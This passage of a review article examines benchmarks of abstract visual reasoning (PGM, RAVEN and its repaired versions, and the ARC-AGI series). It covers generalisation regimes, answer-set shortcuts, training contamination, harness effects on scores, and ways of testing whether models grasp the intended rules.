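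- **Held-out shape colour:** no training puzzle has a rule about the colour of shapes, and every test puzzle has one.
- **Held-out line type:** the same, for the type of line.

Their network, WReN, puts each candidate into the empty place and compares all pairs of the nine panels:

```
score of a candidate = f( sum of g(y, z) over all pairs of panels y and z )
```

Here *f* and *g* are small networks, and the candidate with the highest score is the answer. Barrett and colleagues trained a separate copy for each regime. The middle column below shows how it did on new puzzles like those in its training set:

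| Regime | New puzzles of the training kind | Test puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Interpolation | 79.0% | 64.4% |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Held-out pairs of triples | 63.9% | 41.9% |
| Held-out triples | 63.4% | 19.0% |
| Held-out line type | 59.5% | 14.4% |
| Held-out shape colour | 59.1% | 12.5% |
| Extrapolation | 69.3% | 17.2% |

The test sets differ in difficulty, so the drop within each row is more informative than differences between rows. WReN lost about 15 points on values between those seen in training and about 20 on new combinations of familiar rules. In the last four regimes it lost 44 points or more and scored close to chance. A network that saw only the eight candidates scored 22.4% in the neutral regime, so scores below 20% are no evidence that WReN used the matrix.

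The result for shape colour may simply be because the networks learned to ignore it. In training, the colours of the shapes either stayed the same or varied as a distraction, so ignoring them did not hurt performance. Barrett and colleagues say that a person who can apply XOR to the colour of lines would almost certainly be able to do the same with the colour of shapes. This seems right for someone new to the puzzles, but a person who had solved a million of them in which shape colour never mattered might ignore it too.

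Extrapolation may fail for a different reason. The extrapolation puzzles have the same rules as the interpolation puzzles, so Barrett and colleagues suspect that WReN couldn't properly perceive values outside its training range. WReN had trouble with perception even in the neutral regime, where it solved 80.1% of single-rule puzzles about the number of shapes but only 26.4% of those about their size.

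### Later results on the same regimes

Later networks have practically solved the neutral regime, and some papers test only that regime. *A Cognitively-Inspired Neural Architecture for Visual Abstract Reasoning* (2023), for example, reports 98.4% on it and calls the other regimes "extremely important", but does not test them.

Progress elsewhere has depended heavily on telling the network which rules each training puzzle contains. Barrett and colleagues had already trained WReN to name the rules, objects and attributes as well as pick the answer. Its score on held-out attribute pairs rose from 27.2% to 51.7%, but its score on extrapolation fell slightly, from 17.2% to 15.5%.

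*Johnny* (2025) shows the effect more clearly because it gives results for the same basic network with and without these rule labels. The last column gives the highest score achieved by this network or those in three other papers: *Triple-CFN* (2024), *Slot Abstractors* (2024), and Małkiński and Mańdziuk's *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks* (2025).

| Regime | Johnny, no rule labels | Johnny, with rule labels | Best network |
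|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 81.0% | 92.2% | 94.6% (Triple-CFN) |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 29.3% | 98.0% | 98.0% (Johnny, Triple-CFN) |
| Held-out pairs of triples | 45.1% | 98.0% | 98.0% (Johnny, Triple-CFN) |
| Held-out triples | 23.1% | 28.5% | 48.8% (DRNet) |
| Held-out line type | 26.2% | 27.0% | 30.1% (MRNet) |
| Held-out shape colour | 12.5% | 14.0% | 16.9% (MRNet) |
| Extrapolation | 18.7% | 13.0% | 39.3% (Slot Abstractor) |

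When trained with rule labels, networks handle new combinations of familiar rules almost perfectly. The labels help very little when a puzzle applies a rule to an attribute it was never paired with in training. This is probably because the Johnny network learns to match each puzzle to a fixed list of rule descriptions, and it sees no training examples of the withheld ones.

The scores in the last column come from more than one network. Of the seven networks that Małkiński and Mańdziuk compare, DRNet has the highest average over the eight regimes, at 58.3%.

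The Slot Abstractor scored 39.3% on extrapolation, more than twice WReN's score. The network first separates each panel into objects, then passes on mainly the relations between them instead of their individual features. A step from the seventh shade to the eighth can then look much like a step from the second to the third. However, the part that finds the objects had been trained on pictures from the neutral regime, which include the upper half of the values, so the test was out of distribution only for the reasoning part. The network still failed on most of the puzzles, which suggests that unfamiliar values are not just a problem of perception.

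*Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) also separates perception from reasoning. Its reasoning step uses lookup tables designed to apply the same learned rule to any feature.

### RAVEN's flaw

Zhang and colleagues created RAVEN in 2019, arguing that PGM was huge but not very varied, so a network could fit its few types of puzzle without learning to reason (Mitchell, 2021, *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*). RAVEN has 70,000 puzzles in seven layouts, such as a single central shape, a 3×3 grid of shapes, or one shape inside another. Each puzzle has 6.29 rules on average, compared with 1.37 in PGM. College students solved about 84% of RAVEN's puzzles, the best network 60% and WReN 15%.

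The flaw was in the wrong answers. RAVEN's program made each of them by changing one attribute of the right answer. For the matrix above, it could have produced this set:

| Candidate | Shape | Size | Shade | Candidates with the same shape + size + shade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Triangle | 5 | 6 | 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 |
| 2 | Square | 5 | 7 | 1 + 6 + 5 = 12 |
| 3 | Triangle | 4 | 7 | 6 + 1 + 5 = 12 |
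| 4 | Triangle | 5 | 7 | 6 + 6 + 5 = 17 |
| 5 | Triangle | 5 | 9 | 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 |
| 6 | Pentagon | 5 | 7 | 1 + 6 + 5 = 12 |
| 7 | Triangle | 2 | 7 | 6 + 1 + 5 = 12 |
| 8 | Triangle | 5 | 3 | 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 |

Among the candidate answers, the most common shape is the triangle, the most common size is 5 and the most common shade is 7. Only candidate 4, the right answer, has all three, so you can find it without looking at the matrix.

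Hu and colleagues trained an ordinary image-processing network on only the eight candidate answers, without the matrix, and it solved about 90% of the puzzles. This context-blind network did better than the students and far better than the best network in the original study, although both had seen the matrix.

Only networks that compare the candidates can use the shortcut. WReN scores each candidate separately, so it can't detect which values are most common. CoPINet, which is designed to contrast the candidates, had outscored people on RAVEN but scored 46.1% on a repaired version of the dataset.

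### Repairing the answer sets

The repaired version, I-RAVEN, makes the candidates by repeated doubling. Start with the right answer and add a copy with a different shape. Then copy both with a different size, and copy all four with a different shade:

```
triangle 5 7     triangle 4 7     triangle 5 6     triangle 4 6
square   5 7     square   4 7     square   5 6     square   4 6
```

Each value now appears in four of the eight answer choices, so counting values no longer helps identify the correct one. The same eight choices would result if any of the other seven were correct.

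RAVEN-FAIR, another repair, also starts with the right answer. It then repeatedly copies any candidate already in the set, changing one attribute each time. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022), in *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, report that a context-blind network scores 12.5% on I-RAVEN, the same as guessing, but 17.2% on RAVEN-FAIR. Because the right answer can be copied from the start, it tends to end up with more near-copies than the other candidates, which may give it away. Małkiński and Mańdziuk recommend I-RAVEN for this reason.

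Many networks have since done well on I-RAVEN. The best version of Johnny scored 99.4% on RAVEN and 99.6% on I-RAVEN, so it doesn't depend on RAVEN's flaw. However, a context-blind test detects only shortcuts in the candidate answers. Mitchell warns that I-RAVEN may contain subtler biases, which a network could pick up from the matrix and the candidate answers together.

Some new benchmarks still make wrong answers the way the original RAVEN did. In *TACIT Benchmark* (2026), each wrong answer to a matrix puzzle differs from the right one in exactly one attribute. The benchmark also has a safer format, in which the model draws the missing panel and a program compares the drawing with the right answer. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) takes 140 picture puzzles from the original RAVEN and shows the model all eight candidate answers. A language model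 that hasn't trained on RAVEN is less likely to have learned the shortcut, but it could still pick the candidate whose features are most common among the eight. Running the same test with the matrix hidden would show whether this happens.

### Unseen rules in A-I-RAVEN

Małkiński and Mańdziuk added held-out rules to I-RAVEN to make A-I-RAVEN, a dataset with ten regimes. In the A/ColorSize regime, for example, colour and size stay constant along each row in training, but both follow some other rule, such as a progression, in the test. The training puzzles include progressions in other attributes but never in these two.

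In their 2025 paper, Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained 14 networks under the same conditions, three times each. The table shows average scores for their own network (PoNG), two other strong ones, and two neuro-symbolic systems:

| Held-out attributes | PoNG | DRNet | SCL | PrAE | ALANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (I-RAVEN) | 95.9% | 90.9% | 83.4% | 19.5% | 27.0% |
| Position | 79.3% | 77.5% | 76.7% | 68.2% | 16.0% |
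| Colour | 80.3% | 70.0% | 65.1% | 47.9% | 15.2% |
| Size | 73.5% | 54.3% | 65.6% | 41.3% | 23.3% |
| Shape | 59.4% | 44.3% | 49.5% | 37.0% | 19.0% |
| Colour and size | 44.7% | 38.3% | 40.8% | 30.0% | 15.1% |
| Colour and shape | 34.3% | 29.5% | 32.0% | 26.7% | 17.7% |
| Size and shape | 32.1% | 31.6% | 33.5% | 25.6% | 15.7% |

These scores look much better than those for held-out attributes in PGM, but part of the difference comes from the puzzles. Most PGM puzzles have only one or two rules, so a network that misses one has at most one other to use. In the I-RAVEN answer set above, a solver that can work out shape and size but not shade can narrow the eight candidates down to two and guess right half the time. A solver that can work out only one of the three attributes can narrow them down to four and guess right a quarter of the time. If the candidates don't differ in the held-out attribute,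 the solver doesn't need it.

PoNG's 59.4% for shape, and all the scores in the last three rows, are therefore weak evidence that any network can apply a familiar rule to a new attribute. PoNG's scores for colour and size are more promising. To interpret them properly, one would need to compare them with the score of a program that applies every rule except the held-out ones and guesses among the remaining candidates.

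A neuro-symbolic system uses a neural network to read the attributes of each panel, then works out the rules by explicit calculation. Two such systems, PrAE and ALANS, did poorly here, but the comparison is probably unfair to PrAE. It scored 19.5% on I-RAVEN, whereas its developers reported 77.0%. It is also very unlikely to be worse at familiar rules than at unseen ones, as these results imply, so its training on I-RAVEN evidently failed under these conditions. *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2022) describes another such system, which scored 87.7% on RAVEN and 88.1% on I-RAVEN. A system that works out the rules instead of comparing candidate answers would be expected to score about the same on both.

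### Reasoning models and I-RAVEN-X

I-RAVEN-X puzzles can have ten panels in a row instead of three, so a sum may have nine terms, and their attributes can take up to 1,000 values. I-RAVEN-X also simulates uncertain perception by adding attributes that vary at random and by replacing exact values with probabilities spread over neighbouring ones. The puzzles come as text, so the model doesn't have to read a picture.

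Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues tested two reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem before answering) in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025). OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 86.6% on I-RAVEN to 17.0% on the hardest version of I-RAVEN-X, and DeepSeek R1 fell from 80.6% to 23.2%. A neuro-symbolic system called ARLC fell only from 98.6% to 88.0%. The hardest version combines all the changes, so these figures alone don't show which of them caused the drops. ARLC is designed for this kind of puzzle and for input in the form of probabilities, while the language models had to work with long lists of numbers. Both language models date from around the beginning of 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

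*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) tested 21 models that accept images, without training them on the puzzles. The test includes 141 matrix puzzles made of abstract shapes, with their own rules and answer sets. The 17 older or smaller models averaged 28.9%, close to guessing in this test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 85.1% at medium reasoning effort and 80.1% at high effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 60.3%, and Claude Opus 5 solved 46.1%.

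People gave the right answer 88.3% of the time on a sample of 30 of these puzzles, with two people answering each one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher, but with so few puzzles the difference is not statistically significant. It scored well below people on the test's other types of abstract puzzle. Some of the abstract puzzles are adapted from public exams, so the models may have seen similar ones in training.

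Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also tried to separate perception from reasoning. They had five models describe and then solve 209 puzzles with realistic pictures, about half of them matrices. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol described about 85% of the puzzles correctly, but gave wrong answers to 9% and 12% of those, respectively. Better perception alone would therefore not remove all their errors. However, a description is only a rough guide to what a model perceives, because the model can use details it doesn't mention.

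### For and against a fixed set of rules

The main argument for these datasets is that they let experimenters control what a network sees in training and in testing. Barrett and colleagues give the example of training a network on steadily increasing numbers and sizes, then testing it on steadily increasing colour intensity. If it succeeds, it has learned something more general than a fact about numbers or sizes. PGM also tests different kinds of generalisation separately. With only a single score, networks that solve 98% of neutral puzzles might seem to have mastered the rules, even though most of them can't apply those rules to an attribute for the first time.

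The main objection to RAVEN is that designers can build solvers around its short, known list of rules. It has four rules and five attributes, so once a program has read the attributes, it can try every rule on the first two rows, keep those that fit and calculate the missing panel. According to *Systematic Abductive Reasoning via Diverse Relation Representations in Vector-symbolic Architecture* (2025), PrAE uses predetermined rule templates, while ALANS learns its rules. If designers have already written a rule into a system, withholding that rule from the training puzzles doesn't make it new to the system.

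A program with hand-built knowledge can do well even on the original test, Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices. Mitchell describes one by Lovett and colleagues that solved 56 of the 60 problems. It had never trained on matrices, but its designers had given it a list of possible relations and changes to look for, and people had already divided the pictures into objects.

High scores can also depend on very large training sets. A network called STSN solved 98.2% of neutral PGM puzzles after training on all 1.2 million examples, but 53.4% after training on 240,000, a fifth of them. *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2023) points out that intelligence test questions are kept secret from the people who take the tests, whereas AI systems train on very similar questions. *Automatic Item Generation of Figural Analogy Problems* (2022) says that such training prepares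 a system for a very restricted set of problems, while people can generalise after a few examples or none.

Practice also helps people. When Barrett and colleagues informally tested people on 18 PGM puzzles, those with a lot of experience of such tests could score above 80%, while newcomers often did badly. This supports the objection, because a test on which practice helps so much is a poor measure of general ability in anyone who has practised.

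In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that developers who can build unlimited knowledge into a system can reach any level of performance on a given task without making the system more general. ARC, the benchmark he introduces there, therefore uses a new rule in every task.

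## What has ARC shown about solving puzzles of a new kind?

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that every puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) uses a new rule so that nobody can prepare for it in advance. AI systems now solve most of the puzzles, but it is unclear how much of this success comes from preparation.

### A worked task

An ARC puzzle, called a task, has at least two demonstrations, each consisting of an input grid and its correct output. The solver then receives one or more test inputs and has two attempts at producing the output for each. Grids can have up to 30×30 squares in ten colours. People see the colours, but language models usually receive them as numbers:

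```
Demonstration 1    Demonstration 2    Test

3 3 3 3            8 8 8 8            6 6 6 6
6 6 6 6            3 3 3 3            8 8 8 8
6 6 6 6            3 3 3 3            8 8 8 8
1 1 1 1            1 1 1 1            3 3 3 3
1 1 1 1            1 1 1 1            3 3 3 3

Output: 3          Output: 8          Output: ?
```

The output is a single square with the colour of the top stripe, so the answer is 6. This is a small version of a real ARC task that *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022) describes. Most ARC tasks have larger outputs, and the solver has to work out the output's size and contents. ARC has no answer choices to compare, so the shortcut that worked on RAVEN is impossible.

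ARC tasks require no language or facts about the world. Chollet and colleagues assume only "core knowledge", such as objects, simple geometry and counting, which children typically have before age four. The public training tasks cover all of these ideas. A new task therefore combines them into an unfamiliar rule, so a few demonstrations can be enough to work it out.

### Public, semi-private and private tasks

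The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the benchmark and a yearly competition. In March 2025 it released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format as the original (now called ARC-AGI-1) but harder tasks. People need about 300 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-2 task, compared with 30 for an ARC-AGI-1 task, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version.

Anyone can train on the public tasks. The foundation uses another 120 tasks, called semi-private, to test commercial models. It doesn't publish these, but it has to send them to the companies' servers, so they could leak. It scores competition entries on a further 120 tasks, which are fully private. Entries run without internet access, so these tasks never leave the computer that does the scoring.

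Between two and ten people without special training tried each ARC-AGI-2 task, and at least two of them solved it. When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the tasks, it means people collectively, and a typical person would score lower.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64×64 squares in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

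The designers had a practical test for whether two games were different enough, which defines "new" more concretely than most benchmarks do. If one program could solve both games and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined, the games probably had too much in common.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

```
level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²
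```

An unfinished level scores zero, and a cap limits the reward for beating the human figure. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so the weights in a five-level game are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. An agent that matches the human figure on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × ¼)/15, or 47%.

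The human figure is roughly the median among people who finished the level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. OpenAI (2026) estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the average human tester would score only 48%. A score of 100% is therefore well above average human performance. An agent also loses no points for reasoning between actions, however long it takes, or for trying out moves in its own simulation of the game.

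There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately out of distribution, with little overlap in how they work. In ARC-AGI-2, public tasks outnumbered private ones by about ten to one.

### From 20% to 91%

The program that won the first competition, in 2020, searched through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the leading method was test-time training, which continues to train a network on each task's demonstrations before it answers. In December of that year, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did much better than any earlier language model, and Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's comment that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results the foundation released on 4 December 2026.

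| Date | Tasks | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1, private | Competition winner | about 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1, private | Test-time training | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computation |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, private | Competition winner (NVARC) | 24.03% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, private | Competition winner (Yi-Chia Chen) | 91.25% |
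| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Later in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the surrounding software |

On ARC-AGI-2, four teams passed the 85% needed for the Grand Prize. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also gives the winning score of 91.25% and confirms that it comes from the hidden tasks. With 120 tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 85% to 95% for that score and from 17% to 32% for the previous year's 24.03%, so the improvement can't be luck.

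*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another highly ranked entry. Several copies of an open language model, each in its own workspace, write and test programs that turn inputs into outputs. A further step inspects the solutions and revises the answers. The system runs on four graphics cards for twelve hours and scored 87.22% on the competition's running leaderboard, which is separate from the final private test. Frieder credits many small choices in design and training rather than a single decisive one.

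### The same model with different software

A language model needs a program called a harness to play the game. The harness sends the model each frame, carries out the action it chooses, and controls how much of its own past the model can see.

OpenAI examined the harness behind GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% score and found two problems. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and short notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the oldest messages instead of dropping them. On the public games, these changes raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

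The foundation then tested GPT-6 Astra in both ways. Its Standard harness lets the model keep only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
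| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Both columns show the same model, and its lowest score with the adapter is far above its best score without it. Astra can evidently work out nearly all of the games. For Astra, at least, the Standard harness mostly measures how well the model copes with losing its earlier reasoning.

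That could still be worth measuring. The foundation believes that a future general AI should manage under these conditions, and the Standard harness treats every company's model alike. But allowing an adapter can change which model looks best. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without, while Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without.

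Other harnesses include help from people who know the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings available to all of a company's customers, but not software made for ARC or containing knowledge of its format. This seems sensible, because with specialised software it is hard to tell how much of the work the designers did.

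In an early experiment, researchers built harnesses with three public games in mind, and the foundation then tried them on the other public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one of these other games but left it at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games, but the evidence seems more mixed, since this harness helped greatly with a game it wasn't built for.

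High scores on the public games mean little. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying recorded human moves. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, used a more interesting method. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens in the game, and use the program to plan its moves. But they also reran every game that scored below 80 with a second model or more reasoning, and kept the better result, which raises the score. People also developed the method while the games were public, so it needs a test on hidden ones.

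### Practice on similar puzzles

A private test set prevents a model from memorising the answers, but Chollet and colleagues argue that it no longer rules out a subtler form of preparation, which they call knowledge-dependent overfitting.

Because a program can check solutions to ARC tasks, a company can have a model invent and solve similar tasks, then train on the reasoning behind the solutions that pass. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that this loop could cover millions of tasks. If the private tasks resemble the public ones, most of them will then be close to tasks the model has already practised. This effectively makes the private set an in-distribution test, even if nobody at the company has seen any of its tasks.

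The foundation's evidence comes from its test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model still called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta" in its reasoning, which matches ARC's colour code. Assigning ARC's ten colours to the numbers at random would get both right about one time in 90.

This is convincing evidence that the training data included ARC material, but much weaker evidence that the material raised the score. The colour code has been public for years, along with hundreds of tasks, so a model could learn it from ordinary web pages. Knowing that 3 means green doesn't help to solve a task either. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell whether the training was accidental or deliberate, and that they "cannot precisely quantify" how much it helps.

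Part of the effect would be easy to measure by randomly swapping the colours, consistently throughout a task. This leaves the rule intact unless it depends on particular colours, in which case it changes in the same way in every grid. A model that has merely adapted to ARC's usual colours should do worse on the altered tasks. But this test would not detect whether a model had trained on millions of similar rules, which is the more important worry.

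Chollet and colleagues also say that human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge in the way that a model's does. This seems too strong, because experienced people did far better than newcomers in the informal test of PGM puzzles. People may differ from models mainly in how much prior knowledge they need, since a person can usually learn an ARC task from the demonstrations without having seen thousands of others.

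Competitors openly practise on artificial tasks, and the winning team of 2025 relied heavily on them. Frieder's entry started from a large language model that someone else had trained, so the same doubt about earlier practice applies to it. Nobody can prepare for any individual task, as originally intended, but people can now prepare for the format as a whole.

ARC-AGI-3 is partly a response to this, since its private games were designed to differ from the public ones, but scores still rose. Leaked games are unlikely to be the main reason, because Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, and the winning systems can run offline. Companies may well have trained their models on similar games since March, but outsiders cannot find out how many games they used or how similar those games were.

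### Training on the test task's own demonstrations

Small networks without any general knowledge offer a cleaner test because their makers know all the training data. TRM, one of the recursive networks tested on Maze-Hard, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Its predecessor, HRM, works similarly on ARC. Chollet and colleagues stress that all the important task-specific training of such networks happens at test time.

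Vakde describes how a comparable network works in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. The network starts with random weights and trains on the demonstrations of all the tasks, including the ones in the test, while the answers to the test inputs stay hidden. Each task has its own embedding, a list of learned numbers that identifies the task. The network then applies what it has learned about each task to that task's test input.

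Training on the demonstrations is within the rules, because they are there to learn from, but it changes what the score means. DT-Net, the maze network, could solve a new maze straight away with its weights fixed. A network with an embedding for every task can't do this with a new ARC task, because it has no embedding for that task until someone trains it further. Its score therefore measures how well the whole procedure of training and answering generalises. The finished network is a collection of solvers for particular tasks, which share some of their weights.

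The procedure may also matter more than the network's design. Vakde used a small ordinary transformer, without the recursive refinement of HRM and TRM, and reports the same level of performance on ARC-AGI-1 after an hour and a half of training on one graphics card. Recursion is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the scores of HRM and TRM. A firmer conclusion would need experiments that change one part at a time, such as removing the recursion from TRM while keeping its training data the same, or withholding the other tasks.

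CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, comes close to that last experiment. It trains a new network with 76,000 weights for each task, using only that task, in about 20 minutes. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, so the demonstrations and the assumptions built into the network's design must be enough for those tasks. TRM's higher score suggests that learning from other tasks also helps, though the two networks differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

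Networks of this kind have also improved. According to Faisal, a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the running leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 in 2026. This is more than four times TRM's score and well above the 2025 winning score, so not all progress on ARC-AGI-2 has come from large models with unknown training data.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

A correct output doesn't prove that the solver found the intended rule. At least three rules fit both demonstrations of the striped task above and give the right answer to the test:

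- give the colour of whatever is highest;
- copy the top left square;
- give the colour that fills the fewest squares.

Copying the top left square is always right for horizontal stripes, just as dead-end filling is always right for perfect mazes. A system that writes programs and tests them on the demonstrations could easily settle on it, because it is probably the shortest program that works. To separate the rules, the experimenter has to change the picture but keep the idea. In this grid, 0 is the background:

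```
0 0 0 0 6 6
0 0 0 0 6 6
0 3 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 8 8 0
```

The highest shape has colour 6, the top left square has colour 0, and the colour with the fewest squares is 3.

*Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* describes a test on this principle. The researchers took the program that came second in the 2020 competition and found tasks it had solved, including the original striped task and one that required moving all objects to a red boundary. They then made new tasks about the same ideas, each with its own demonstrations, and allowed three guesses per task. The program solved 29% of the variations on top and bottom and 8% of those on boundaries, compared with 19% of the original ARC test set. Its success on one boundary task therefore did not show that it could handle boundaries in general.

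*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) extended the method to a full benchmark, with tasks grouped by concept. People generalised across the variations of a concept far better than the programs of that time. Grouping the tasks shows whether a program grasps one idea consistently, which an average over unrelated tasks can hide. The benchmark also includes easier tasks, because its designers suspected that ARC itself might be too hard to reveal much about existing programs.

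Another way to find the rule is to ask the model to describe it. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) asked three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) for both the output grid and a description of the rule for each ConceptARC task. The researchers judged by hand whether these descriptions, and rules written by people, captured the intended idea. A rule can fit the demonstrations without capturing that idea, as "copy the top left square" would in the striped task, where the idea is "highest".

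Checking the rule a model gives can also reveal understanding that its score misses. If the model gives the intended rule but colours one square wrongly, its output gets no credit. The main weakness of this check is that the stated rule may not be the one that produced the answer. This problem doesn't arise when a system writes a program, because the program is the rule that produces the answer, and anyone can run it on new grids.

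Models can complete levels of ARC-AGI-3's games with a wrong theory of the rules. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and the models' reasoning, using AI tools to look for failures and people to check the findings. In the game ka59, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character, which happened to work on that level. The second level required the real rules, which involve matching shapes and pushing, but the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

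Both models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as the arcade game Breakout. Its knowledge from training hindered it, because it wasted actions testing rules that the new game didn't have.

### Astra's notes on unfamiliar games

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored below 1%. GPT-6 Astra seems to work out how the games function much more reliably. Under the Standard harness, it kept compact notes in a notation it made up for each game. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records where the player is, that it carries nothing and which way it faces. Others list the lengths of moving parts, the buttons that control them and the order in which to change them.

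With a different harness that let it run code, Astra wrote small programs for each game. In tu93, a maze-like game with guards, it began with a program called maze_solver.py, then added others for combat and moving patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. With this kind of check, a solver can find errors in its rules before they make it lose a level.

The foundation chose these examples from many, so they can't show how often Astra's notes are right. The action counts are better evidence. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The designers had aimed for levels that random play would solve at most once in 10,000 attempts, so finishing one quickly requires a fairly accurate idea of how it works.

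A wrong theory can succeed by luck on an early level, as in ka59, but it is much less likely to work on all the later levels, which combine several rules. A score of 99.9% across 55 hidden games is therefore very unlikely to have come from wrong theories that happened to work. Astra may have practised on many games with similar rules, but it still had to work out each game's goal and which rules applied, and it could not have got these from a stored solution.

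The foundation calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence. The games are small, always respond to an action in the same way, and have a definite goal. According to Faisal, a fourth version of ARC is planned for early 2027 and will test whether AI systems can come up with new ideas.

### Testing a model whose training data are secret

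Outsiders don't know what models like Astra were trained on, but an experimenter can still control when the test tasks are written and how they differ from each other.

The most reliable protection is to write new tasks after the company has finished training the model, and to keep them hidden. The tasks should also differ in kind from anything public, because otherwise practice on imitations of public tasks may prepare the model for them. The test used to decide whether two ARC-AGI-3 games are distinct could help check this. If a short program solves both a new task and a public one, the new task is probably too similar. Once a tester sends hidden tasks to a company's server, they are at best semi-private, so testing a later model from that company requires a new set.

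Variations are easier to make and can show what a score depends on. If a model solves ten tasks only in their original colours and one only after the colours change, it probably relies on the familiar colours, since chance would produce such an uneven split only about 1% of the time. Variations on the underlying idea, as in ConceptARC, take more work than colour changes because each needs new demonstrations. Researchers should also test people on them, in case the new tasks are harder.

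When a model solves a task, the tester can also ask it for the rule and apply that rule, by hand or with a program, to a new input on which likely shortcuts and the intended rule give different answers. The model answers the new input too. If its answer and the stated rule's answer both match the intended rule's, the model's answer and its stated rule are much better supported than by the original answer alone. If the model's answer differs from the stated rule's, the model probably doesn't use that rule. On the grid of scattered shapes above, if the model's stated rule is "take the highest colour" but its answer is 0, it has most likely copied the top left square.
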